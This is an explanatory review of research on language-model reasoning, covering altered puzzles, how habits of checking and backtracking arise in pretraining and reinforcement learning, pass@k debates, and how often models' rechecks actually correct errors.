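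The steps of a solution can follow from one another even when the method doesn't suit the problem. The usual solution to the ant puzzle is an example. It assumes that each ant picks a direction at random, which gives eight cases. Two of them avoid a collision, so the probability of a collision is 3/4. The mistake is in the assumption, but every later step is correct and none conflicts with it. A model that has learned to write good continuations of a solution can therefore continue coherently from a bad start.

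Pretraining also does little to train a model to check the assumption. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 ant puzzles, and 999 of them are the standard version. A model that ignores the wording and always gives "3/4" a probability of 0.999 has an average error of about 0.008 on the answer. Using the wording to predict every answer with certainty would bring the error to 0, a reduction of only about 0.008 per puzzle. By comparison, going from an even guess between two answers to certainty about the right one reduces the error by 0.69.

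In this example, the model's 99.9% confidence is also correct on average across all the puzzles it has seen, and is badly wrong only for the altered one. A model can be rightly confident about a familiar kind of problem and still be overconfident whenever someone has deliberately changed the problem.

### Do fixes work on other problems?

Developers can train a model to answer a trick question once it becomes famous, so a correct answer is then weak evidence that the model would handle a different question of the same kind. A general fix should work on alterations that nobody has published, and the model should still solve the original puzzles. A model that treated every riddle as altered would score well on *The Riddle Riddle*'s plain questions but fail the real riddles.

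By that standard, Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is encouraging, because it did well on both kinds. Its developers are unlikely to have patched all 30 riddles one by one. But some of the alterations may have been in its training data. One altered riddle is about a lion that hasn't eaten in three days, where the original says three years, and *PHANTOM RECALL* had already printed nearly the same change in 2025.

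General instructions help somewhat. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues wrote a long prompt that told models to read the problem twice, avoid unstated assumptions and check the answer against the question. It raised the accuracy of five open models by 5 to 10 percentage points, but the best still solved only 56% of the altered puzzles. Wu and colleagues found that telling two models to check first whether a task was feasible made them much better at spotting impossible ones. A stricter format that required an explicit verdict on feasibility helped less, perhaps because models sometimes wrote the verdict but did not act on it.

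To keep worked examples from misleading a model, Wang and colleagues had it compare the example with the new problem, write down what carried over, and then solve the problem without seeing the example's solution. With this method, GPT-4.1's score on AIME 2025 rose from 34% to 48%. The method is more general than a warning about a single puzzle because it makes the model do the comparison that models skip when they misapply a solution.

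An instruction that works alone may fail in a longer prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) tried the four-step instruction on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a short prompt, the instruction produced the right answer to the car-wash question in all 100 trials. In a commercial interview-coaching product's prompt, which was more than 60 lines long, it produced the right answer in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

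Jo blames style instructions such as "Lead with specifics" for pushing the model to answer before it reasons. One response did recommend walking first and then correctly explain that the car had to be there. But only 7 of the 40 responses to the long prompts mentioned that requirement, so most of them hadn't just answered too soon. The long prompts also differed from the short one in many other ways. The perfect score is hard to interpret too, because none of the three conditions tested the plain question, which Sonnet 4.6 might have answered correctly without help.

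Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind on ordinary questions. The five best models on *Humanity's First Exam* got at most 4% of single attempts wrong, so they can't have given familiar but unsuitable answers more often than that. This limit applies to easy questions in general, and the rate could be higher on puzzles altered to mislead models.

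## Where do habits of checking and backtracking come from?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve the car-wash question by stating the goal first, but it didn't do so reliably unless told to. Stating a goal, checking a result and abandoning a failed approach are reasoning habits, and researchers disagree about where models get them. DeepSeek described reflection as emerging during reinforcement learning, while others have found it in models with only pretraining. These accounts are compatible, because pretraining supplies the habits, usually in small amounts, and reinforcement learning makes them common if they lead to right answers.

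### Reflection in R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. The first, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with no worked examples in between. It wrote 16 attempts at each question, and a program rewarded right answers and the required format. The training algorithm, GRPO, then compared each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

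Leaving format aside, suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. Each right attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so training makes the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

R1-Zero's reward included no term for checking. Yet as the model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, its use of a set of ten words, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and became much more frequent after step 8,000. Partway through one algebra problem, the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the beginning.

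The word counts are weak evidence on their own. The list includes "but" and "however", which are also common in text without any checking, and longer answers contain more of every word. DeepSeek also doubled the length limit at step 8,200, close to when "wait" started to appear much more often. More importantly, according to the report's appendix, the pretraining data contained a lot of written-out reasoning, and some of the web pages contained many answers by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero had therefore probably been trained on many examples of reflection before reinforcement learning began.

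The public used the second model, R1. DeepSeek first trained it on thousands of examples of reasoning that included reflection and verification, which people and another model had rewritten in a conversational first-person style. According to DeepSeek's report, R1's vivid reasoning mainly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". R1's use of "wait" is therefore poor evidence of what reinforcement learning produces by itself.

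Still, reinforcement learning affects how often models reflect. *SRPO* (2025), from the Chinese company Kuaishou, reports the same pattern in Qwen2.5-32B, which checked its work little at first and steadily more as training went on. Training on mathematics alone led the model to recheck its steps, while training on programming alone mostly led it to write the program straight away.

### Planted errors

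To find out whether reflection exists before reinforcement learning, researchers have to test pretrained models. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from the company Essential AI, tested 40 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. They came from three OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers gave the checkpoints faulty reasoning to correct, which they usually made as follows:

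1. They took a question with a correct chain of thought.
2. They had a stronger model add small errors that led to a wrong answer.
3. They put "Wait," at the end and let the checkpoint continue.

This is the same kind of test as changing 144 to 134 in the bakery problem, except that the planted text continues to the wrong answer, 77, before the model starts writing.

The questions covered mathematics, code, logic and trivia. One 7B checkpoint, after only 198 billion tokens of pretraining, continued with "we forgot the cow!" In 231 of 240 combinations of checkpoint and question set, the model recovered from at least one planted error. That criterion is easy to meet, since some sets had thousands of questions. Better evidence is that accuracy rose with the logarithm of pretraining compute, with an average correlation of 0.76, and that the models also acknowledged errors explicitly more often.

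The researchers also tried leaving out "Wait,", and replacing it with "Wait, I made a mistake". On a set of school mathematics problems, the results fitted a simple formula:

accuracy with "Wait," = r × A + (1 − r) × B

Here r is how often "Wait," led the model to acknowledge an error. A is its accuracy when the prompt already contains an acknowledgment of the error, and B is its accuracy without a trigger, counting only right answers that don't mention an error. So once the model had acknowledged an error itself, it did about as well as when the prompt included the acknowledgment. More pretraining raised r.

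Correcting their own mistakes was harder for the models. This test used only questions that every checkpoint of a given size had got wrong, so they were hard by design. Models made at least one correction in 154 of the 240 combinations. With more pretraining, the models wrote more often that they had made a mistake, but their accuracy improved much less consistently, so they seem to have learned to acknowledge mistakes before they could reliably correct them.

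Pretrained models also rarely reflect without a trigger. *From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found reflection in about 0.6% of a pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's answers to mathematics problems. When given a reasoning model's work up to the point where that model had written "wait", the pretrained model reflected in 18.6% of cases. The borrowed text may have helped partly by setting a style to continue, but the pretrained model must have learned in pretraining what tends to come next in that style.

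### The Countdown experiments

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, investigated why reinforcement learning helps some models much more than others. They used Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. To make 24 from 3, 5 and 9, a player might write:

*9 × 3 − 5 = 22. That isn't 24, so try something else. 3 × 5 + 9 = 24.*

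The researchers looked for four habits in what the models wrote.

| Habit | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking a result systematically | "That isn't 24" |
| Backtracking | Abandoning an approach that fails | "Try something else" |
| Subgoal setting | Breaking a problem into smaller steps | "First make 15" |
| Backward chaining | Working back from the goal | "24 − 9 is 15, so I need 15 from 3 and 5" |

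Researchers gave Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, two pretrained models of similar size, the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning. Both started with similarly low scores. After about 30 steps, Qwen began to write much longer answers and improve quickly. It finished at about 60% accuracy, compared with 30% for Llama.

Qwen's improvement coincided with more verification and backtracking, which Llama hardly used. Before reinforcement learning, the pretrained Qwen already showed all four habits more often than Llama, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Gandhi and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviour that occurs in successful attempts, so it cannot reinforce backtracking in a model that never backtracks.

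To test whether the habits caused the improvement, they prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write Countdown solutions using particular habits. They trained Llama briefly on these solutions, a step they call priming, and then repeated the reinforcement learning.

| Llama's training before reinforcement learning | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Solutions with no reasoning | 30–35% |
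| Solutions with placeholder tokens instead of reasoning | 30–35% |
| Solutions showing all four habits | As good as Qwen or better |
| The same, but only wrong solutions | The same as with right solutions |

Length can't be the explanation, since the placeholder examples were as long as those with all four habits. Most surprisingly, the last row shows that Llama needed examples of how to search for a solution, but it didn't matter whether the search had found one.

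After Llama was primed with all four habits, reinforcement learning increased its use of backtracking and verification and reduced its use of the other two, perhaps because trial and error works well in Countdown. We can't tell from these experiments whether verification would be enough by itself, because every priming set with real reasoning included backtracking.

Priming on Countdown solutions also taught Llama about the game, so Gandhi and colleagues changed its pretraining instead. They searched OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and found that verification and backtracking were rare even there. They made two datasets of 8.3 million tokens each, one from pages that showed these habits and one from pages that mostly didn't, and had a larger Qwen model rewrite both in the same format. Llama improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning after further pretraining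 on the first dataset, but improved little after further pretraining on the second.

This is good evidence that text showing these habits can prepare a model to benefit from reinforcement learning. But it comes from one game and small models, and Llama improved somewhat without any preparation.

### Separating the pattern from the content

Reinforcement learning rewarded only right answers, so it may have undone any bad arithmetic that Llama learned from the wrong solutions. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) avoided this complication by using imitation alone. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct solutions with long chains of thought from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. They then repeated the training on versions of these solutions in which they had damaged either the content or the order of the steps, and on an equal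 number of solutions that reached wrong answers.

| Training examples | Average accuracy on four mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2% |
| Correct solutions, undamaged | 66.3% |
| **Content changed** | |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits randomised | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0% |
| All digits randomised | 2.7% |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
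| **Order changed** | |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2% |
| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5% |
| 67% of steps replaced with steps from other solutions | 52.0% |

(The paper prints 56.7% as the average without this training, but the four scores behind it average 54.2%.)

Li and colleagues highlight that training on solutions with wrong answers left accuracy only 3.2 percentage points lower than training on correct solutions. However, the correct solutions had raised accuracy by only 12.1 points, so the wrong answers removed about a quarter of the gain. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the model solved 5 without this training, 9 after training on wrong answers and 12 after training on correct solutions. Content matters, but most of the benefit remained even when every example had a wrong answer.

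Performance collapses when all the digits are random but falls only slightly when 70% are, probably because training on the partly randomised text still favours the right digit. A random digit matches the original one time in ten, so with 70% of digits randomised, the original digit appears in its place 37% of the time and any other particular digit 7% of the time. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely, and the model learns to write numbers that have nothing to do with the problem.

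Shuffling 67% of the steps removed about three quarters of the gain from training, although each step was intact and about the right problem. Deleting or replacing the same share left the model no better than it was without this training. Models trained on shuffled steps or on steps from other solutions learned the words used in reflection but not when to use them. After training on shuffled steps, the model began over 92% of its responses with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. A model trained on steps from other solutions would announce a "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

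This is the clearest evidence that a model can copy a pattern of reasoning apart from its content, because the experiment altered each separately. Most of the changes to the content left more than half of the gain, as long as the steps stayed in order. Only about a quarter remained when the steps were unchanged but most of them were out of order. A model that had only memorised solutions should have done badly after training on wrong answers and random digits. The model in the experiment seems to have learned from the examples how one step should follow from another, and filled in the steps with mathematics it had already learned.

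The separation isn't perfect. Whether one step follows from another depends on the content of both, and a wrong solution from a good model may contain mostly correct steps. Shuffling only a third of the steps was no worse than randomising 70% of the digits, so the contrast depends on how heavily the researchers altered the steps or digits.

Kou and colleagues' finding that exploratory passages seemed to be useful points the same way.

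### Does reinforcement learning create abilities or select them?

If pretrained models already contain some reflection, they may also contain the abilities that reinforcement learning seems to add. The main test of this uses a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

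Suppose a test has two problems. A pretrained model solves the first 20% of the time and the second 2% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to zero.

| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 11% | 62% | Over 99% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is much better if it gets one attempt, but the original can solve more problems if it gets many.

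Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the originals usually caught up within tens to hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made the models better at finding solutions they could already reach, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

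With so many attempts, a model can reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems. The original model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems from a set of school mathematics questions. Luck is also a poor explanation for the programming results, because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by accident.

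They also checked whether the original model was likely to write the trained model's answers. Those answers had low perplexity under the original model, similar to the answers it was most likely to write itself. This part of the evidence is thin, since it covers two problems with 16 answers each.

A high pass@256 also isn't much use to someone who can't tell which of the 256 answers is right. Making a rare solution reliable is a real improvement, even if it isn't a new ability in Yue and colleagues' sense. They leave open whether models trained for much longer would overtake the original ones.

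Imitation extended what a model could solve. A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning outperformed its original version at every number of attempts tested. In these experiments, this more literal form of copying added more than letting a model learn from its own attempts, because the copied text contained reasoning that the model would hardly ever have produced itself.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2026) that reinforcement learning can teach new skills by combining old ones. A model might be able to rotate the letters of a word and to shift them, but not do both in sequence. If it learns to do so in general, it has gained a new skill, even though it already had both parts.

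Later studies disagree about when this happens, and the training problems seem to explain much of the disagreement. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that training on separate mathematical skills greatly improved those skills but mostly didn't help with problems that needed two of them together. Training on combinations works better. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models trained on two-part problems also improved on three-part ones, with accuracy rising from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter model. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks improved the separate skills, but training on separate skills improved the combined tasks less reliably.

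Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, also used Countdown to study the structure of solutions. An expression such as (a + b) × (c − d) splits the work evenly, while a − (b × (c + d)) nests one step inside another. After reinforcement learning, models could handle problems with more numbers than they had seen in training, as well as unfamiliar structures. They learned the evenly split expressions first and continued to struggle with those with most of the work on the right-hand side.

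*Select and Improve* (2026) identifies a limit of reinforcement learning. Its models had to solve chains of small algebra problems, using each result in the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts substantially improved models that had first seen examples of two-part chains. Without those examples, it didn't help at all, even though the models could solve the separate parts. The paper acknowledges that this result is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' work.

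One possible explanation is that the models without examples never completed a chain, so they had no successful attempts to learn from. The same would apply to a Llama model that never backtracks.

The difference between "creating" and "selecting" may also be smaller than the dispute suggests. Suppose a problem takes five steps and a model gets each one right 20% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 3,000 attempts, and its pass@256 is 8%. If training on shorter problems raises each step to 90%, the model solves the five-step problem 59% of the time. Measured by pass@256, it has gained a new ability, even though training only made it more likely to take steps it could already take.

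### Copied form, new material

The word "wait" is the easiest part of the habit to copy, and perhaps the least important. Most of the gain in Li and colleagues' experiment remained when they removed the sentences with words like this. In Countdown, Qwen dropped the words on its own. It first wrote comments such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high", and later tried one combination after another until one worked. The models trained on shuffled steps still used the words, but did not acquire the habit of checking and backtracking.

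When the habit works, the model repeats a sequence of moves, such as comparing the result with the goal and trying something else if they differ. But it has to get the result, the goal and the next thing to try from the current problem. For example, a model that gets 22 from 3, 5 and 9 can reject it because the target is 24, without having seen a document about those numbers. The model repeats the moves roughly as a new sentence repeats the rules of grammar. This claim is only about where the moves come from, because a model can make them on new material and still miss the error.

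It is getting harder to tell whose text a model is repeating. DeepSeek's pretraining data already contained answers from OpenAI's models. A newer model that writes "wait" straight after pretraining may have learned the habit from the published output of a model that acquired it through reinforcement learning. Finding reflection in a pretrained model therefore doesn't prove that text written by people was enough to produce it.

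## When a model says "wait" and rechecks its work, does it find errors?

A model that habitually checks its work may still miss its errors. In the open models researchers have examined, most rechecks confirm what the model already wrote, and only a few correct a wrong answer. Rechecking seems to work better when something outside the model shows that an answer is wrong, or when the model has trained on its own mistakes.

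### Wording and function

Language models sometimes write what looks like a correction when there is nothing to correct. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) takes its title from the classical name for going back on one's words to strengthen, soften or withdraw them. It gives the example "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." The first sentence denies something nobody had said, so the second corrects no error.

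Boggia counted emphatic constructions of this kind in texts by three Claude models. The models used more of them than people did in speeches (33.5 per 10,000 words against 14.9), but fewer in informal answers to questions (1.3 against 8.2). These differences are tentative, because neither would remain statistically significant after a strict adjustment for the number of genres tested, and the human speeches date from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

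In a chain of thought, "wait" can introduce a real correction. To find out whether it does, researchers compare the answer before and after the recheck. Suppose a model solves 100 problems like the one about the baker's rolls and then rechecks every answer:

| First answer | Right after rechecking | Wrong after rechecking |
|---|---|---|
| Right (80) | 76 | 4 |
| Wrong (20) | 3 | 17 |

The model corrected 15% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5% of its right ones, but its accuracy still fell from 80% to 79%, because it had four times as many right answers to spoil. If *a* is the share of first answers that are right, *c* the share of wrong answers the model corrects, and *s* the share of right answers it spoils, then

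change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − as

Rechecking therefore helps only if c/s is greater than a/(1 − a), so a more accurate model needs more reliable checks. At 80% accuracy, a model has to correct wrong answers at more than 4 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. At 95%, the ratio has to be more than 19.

### Second thoughts in 2023

The best-known early test gave discouraging results. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again. In one version, a program with the right answer stopped the process as soon as the model gave it. In the other, the model had no outside feedback.

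| Model and test | First answer | Two rounds, stopping when right | Two rounds, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Stopping the model once its answer is right prevents it from changing a right answer to a wrong one, so accuracy can't fall. It also lets lucky guesses raise accuracy. The common-sense questions have five options each, so a model that picked an untried option at random whenever its answer was wrong would fix about half its errors in two rounds. Guessing this way would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%.

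Without feedback, every model did worse after two rounds of review than at first. Some of the drops are small, and GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per test, but GPT-3.5's common-sense score nearly halved. Huang and colleagues suggest that asking the model to review its answer pushed it towards other options, many of which looked relevant. Their main explanation is that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

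Extra computation helped more when models used it for fresh attempts. In another experiment, copies of GPT-3.5 debated school mathematics problems and got 83.0% right with nine responses per problem. Taking the most common of nine independent answers gave 88.2%.

### What happens after the first answer?

Those models had little or no training in checking their work. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied eight open reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, that reflect without being asked. The researchers used another language model to find every line in a chain of thought that gave an answer, and counted the text between consecutive answers as a reflection. Each model produced 3,427 solutions to problems from five mathematics collections.

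Over 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised a model's average accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 90% sounds worse than it is. Most first answers were already right, and a good check of a right answer should confirm it. A better measure is how many of the errors reflection removed, after subtracting the right answers it spoiled. Averaging the scores that Kang and colleagues print for the eight models gives these results:

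| Problem collection | First answer right | Final answer right | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 90.9% | 94.7% | 42% |
| AMC | 88.5% | 89.0% | 5% |
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 73.8% | 2% |
| Olympiad Bench | 69.2% | 75.1% | 19% |
| AIME 2025 | 62.1% | 64.2% | 5% |

On MATH500, the easiest collection, reflection seems to have removed a large share of the errors. Many of these may have been slips that a model can spot if it knows the method. But part of the gain may come from how the study scored first answers. AIME answers are whole numbers, whereas MATH500 and Olympiad Bench also ask for expressions and answers in several parts. The scoring program could easily have marked an unfinished or oddly written first answer as wrong. People who checked a sample of the extracted answers rejected about 6%, and the whole gain on MATH500 is only 3.8 points.

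*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also found this sort of false correction. It looked at what two open models did after giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1 changed five wrong answers to right ones, all by fixing the formatting. QwQ didn't correct any wrong answers, and it changed three right answers to wrong ones.

Models also recheck intermediate results, and a count of final answers misses these rechecks. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to label each step in solutions by four open models. Often about a third or more of the steps were reflective. In Qwen3-8B, 40% to 58% of the reflective steps rechecked earlier results, and most of the rest reconsidered the approach. About 85% to 95% of the rechecks found no error.

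The remaining 5% to 15% of rechecks did correct something, so a solution with 20 rechecks would contain one to three corrections. But the models don't seem to recheck most where they are most likely to be wrong. All four reflected most on MATH500, although they make more errors on the AIME problems.

Reflections are useful as training text even when they correct nothing. Kang and colleagues took solutions that reached the right answer and kept repeating it, and made six versions of each by cutting it off after the first to the sixth appearance of the answer. They trained two small models on each version, using the same number of tokens. Models trained on the longest solutions were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of these points, and reflection for the other 0.3.

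Kang and colleagues suggest that reflections show a model several ways to solve the same problem. This would also explain why Kou and colleagues found exploratory passages useful.

### Planted errors

A model may fail to correct an error because it can't recognise it, or because it doesn't look. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by planting the same error in two places. In the simplest example, the statement that 1 + 1 is 3 appears either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer. The measure is

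blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's / accuracy when it is the user's)

For example, a model has a blind spot of 65% if it reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's but 28% of the time when the error is its own. The average blind spot across 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. These models could often recognise the error but didn't correct it in their own text.

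Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the word can trigger a real correction. Tsui attributes the blind spot to post-training. In most of the ordinary collections of example answers, the median answer contained no words such as "wait" or "hmm". In two collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 such words per answer.

The results were much weaker for mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. Even when Tsui presented these mistakes as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to recognize the rest.

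Reasoning models often write "wait", but they too have trouble abandoning a bad line of thought. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started models' chains of thought with text about a different question, such as a passage on photosynthesis when the problem was about polynomials. When asked whether such text addressed the question, the larger models nearly always identified it as irrelevant. But when the same text opened their own reasoning, they tended to continue it. In the worst case, accuracy fell 92% below its normal level.

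Yang and colleagues read 30 of a 70-billion-parameter model's failures. In 29, the model had an "aha moment" and rechecked a detail of what it had written, but didn't detect that it was solving the wrong problem. In 16 of 30 successful cases, a similar moment led it back to the right question, so you can't tell from the wording alone whether a check will work.

The researchers also tried ending the planted text with "But wait, let me think again." This helped most when the text contained a wrong solution to the right problem, or a complete solution to a slightly different one. Even then, accuracy recovered to at most about half its normal level. A general instruction to look for mistakes had almost no effect.

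These figures show that a model can recognise a fault when asked and still fail to act on it while reasoning. They don't show how often a model's reasoning goes wrong, because a model would rarely start on an unrelated problem by itself.

### Changing an answer without words

Some models can change their answer without writing anything. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied the 3.5-billion-parameter model Huginn-0125. It passes its internal vectors through the same four layers repeatedly, 30 times in this study, instead of writing a chain of thought. Because the number of passes varied during training, it can answer after any of them. Cui and Ye recorded the probability it gave each of the four options in a multiple-choice question after every pass.

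One question asks what starfish are, given that they aren't fish. The model first spread its probability across the options, then favoured "fish", and finally settled on "echinoderm". Cui and Ye counted a reversal when one option led for at least three passes in a row and a different option later led for at least three passes and became the final answer.

Reversals occurred in 32% of cases, and in 72% of these the abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. Models that fail on altered puzzles also start with a familiar-looking answer, but here further computation often replaced it.

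The final answer was right in 52% of reversals. Cui and Ye report that accuracy was 34% higher in cases with a reversal than in those without, which would put accuracy without a reversal at about 39%. Reversing may not have caused the difference, because the two groups contain different questions. The breakdown of abandoned answers lists only the three wrong options, so either the model never abandoned a right answer or the breakdown omits those cases. If it omits them, we can't tell how much harm reversals did.

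The study covers only one model, Huginn, and 260 questions. Still, Huginn wrote no "wait" before answering, so its reversals can't be a habit of wording. At least this model can reconsider an answer without writing words that signal it is doing so.

### When does rechecking help?

An outside check helps because it tells the model which answers to reconsider. Chen and colleagues took 62 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer, and cut off the reasoning after the first wrong answer. They then prompted the models to look for the cause of the error, consider alternatives and change strategy. The models corrected 43 of the 62.

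Chen and colleagues credit the richer kind of reflection. But they selected only wrong answers, so the models had no chance to change a right answer to a wrong one, and asking for the cause of an error implies that there is one. They also didn't compare this prompt with simply asking for a new solution. The experiment does show that the models could solve many of these problems once somebody else had identified the wrong answers.

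A model can sometimes check its result against a fact given in the problem. In one of the study's examples, DeepSeek-R1 used a diagram's coordinates to calculate that a triangle had an area of 81, although the problem said that part of the triangle had an area of 288. The model detected the contradiction, correctly concluded that the coordinates were only for drawing, and started again. This kind of check is more likely to expose a mistake than rereading the same calculation, because it uses a fact the model didn't have to calculate.

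The benefit of rechecking should also depend on difficulty, and be greatest on problems the model can solve but often gets wrong. If a model is already right 98% of the time, correcting 40% of its errors gains 0.8 percentage points, but changing 1% of its right answers to wrong ones loses about 1 point. On problems far beyond its ability, the model has no good way to recognise an error. The evidence for this is mixed. In results from Kang and colleagues, the gains from reflection were smallest on AIME 2024 and AMC and largest on Olympiad Bench, with no steady pattern by difficulty, and the scoring problem makes the larger gains hard to trust.

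However, skipping all rechecks would be a mistake. Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first or third answer, depending on whether another model predicted that the problem needed more reflection. This saved 24.5% of the tokens but lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 81.8%.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) did better with a more selective method. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, they found that "wait" tended to have a lower probability when the reflection merely agreed with earlier text, so they blocked the word only when its probability was low. Answers from five models became 8% to 19% shorter, with almost no change in accuracy.

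Nearly all these findings come from open models, because researchers need to read the unedited chain of thought. The strongest models of late 2026 may check their work better. When Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis on MiniMax-M2, a newer open model, they found more effective self-monitoring.

### Learning from its own mistakes

The obvious way to teach correction is to put mistakes and their corrections into the training examples. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, using three small models, four-digit multiplication and 4×4 Sudoku. They planted errors in a fifth of the training solutions. For example, one step in multiplying 1,234 by 5,678 is 9,872 + 86,380 = 96,252. An altered solution contains three lines in its place:

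1. The sum with a wrong result, 106,252.
2. The words "Ah! I made a mistake".
3. The sum with the right result, 96,252.

Wu and colleagues trained the models to predict the second and third lines but not the first, so the models didn't practise making the error. The researchers then tested them on new planted errors and on natural errors made by copies of the same models trained only on correct solutions.

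| Model and task | Planted errors noticed | Natural errors noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even in the last row, the model corrected only 40% of the natural errors. Models often wrote that they had made a mistake and then repeated the same wrong line. Overall accuracy rose by less than 5 points in multiplication. In Sudoku, it rose by about 10 points for two models and not at all for the third. Accuracy may have risen more in Sudoku because checking a move is easier than finding one, while checking a multiplication takes about as much work as doing it.

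The planted errors were realistic. For multiplication, the program that made them could exactly reproduce at least 95% of the natural errors, given 10,000 tries at each. But it placed errors at random, while a model's own errors depend on the situation. A random error usually differs from what the model would have calculated, so the model can detect it by comparing the two. If the model made the error itself, repeating the calculation is likely to give the same wrong result. This would explain the repeated lines, though Wu and colleagues do not settle on a mechanism.

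Training on another model's real mistakes didn't help either. Kang and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen2.5 models on solutions by Qwen3-8B. Changing the share of solutions in which Qwen3-8B had corrected a wrong answer, from none to all, made no clear difference to how often the trained models corrected their own wrong answers.

Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, trained each model on its own failures instead. The model tries out steps, and a program checks them. Each failed attempt becomes a training example that teaches the model to return to the point where it went wrong.

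In one task, the model has to find a route through a network while seeing only the moves available from its current position, so it may reach a dead end several moves after a wrong turn. A model with 600 million parameters solved 3.8% of these problems after training only on correct routes, and 76.5% after training that included its own failures. A larger model solved 65% of a mixed set of 4×4 Sudoku puzzles after training only on correct solutions, and 82% after training that included its own failures.

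These studies suggest that a model can learn to write corrections by imitating them, but that learning to catch errors depends on training with errors the model makes itself. The comparison is imperfect because Beresnev and colleagues' models also had outside help during the test. Dead ends in the network became visible when the model reached them, and in Sudoku the software added a note on why an abandoned attempt had failed. More training on failures made the models better at choosing where to return, but usually lowered the share of Sudoku puzzles they solved.

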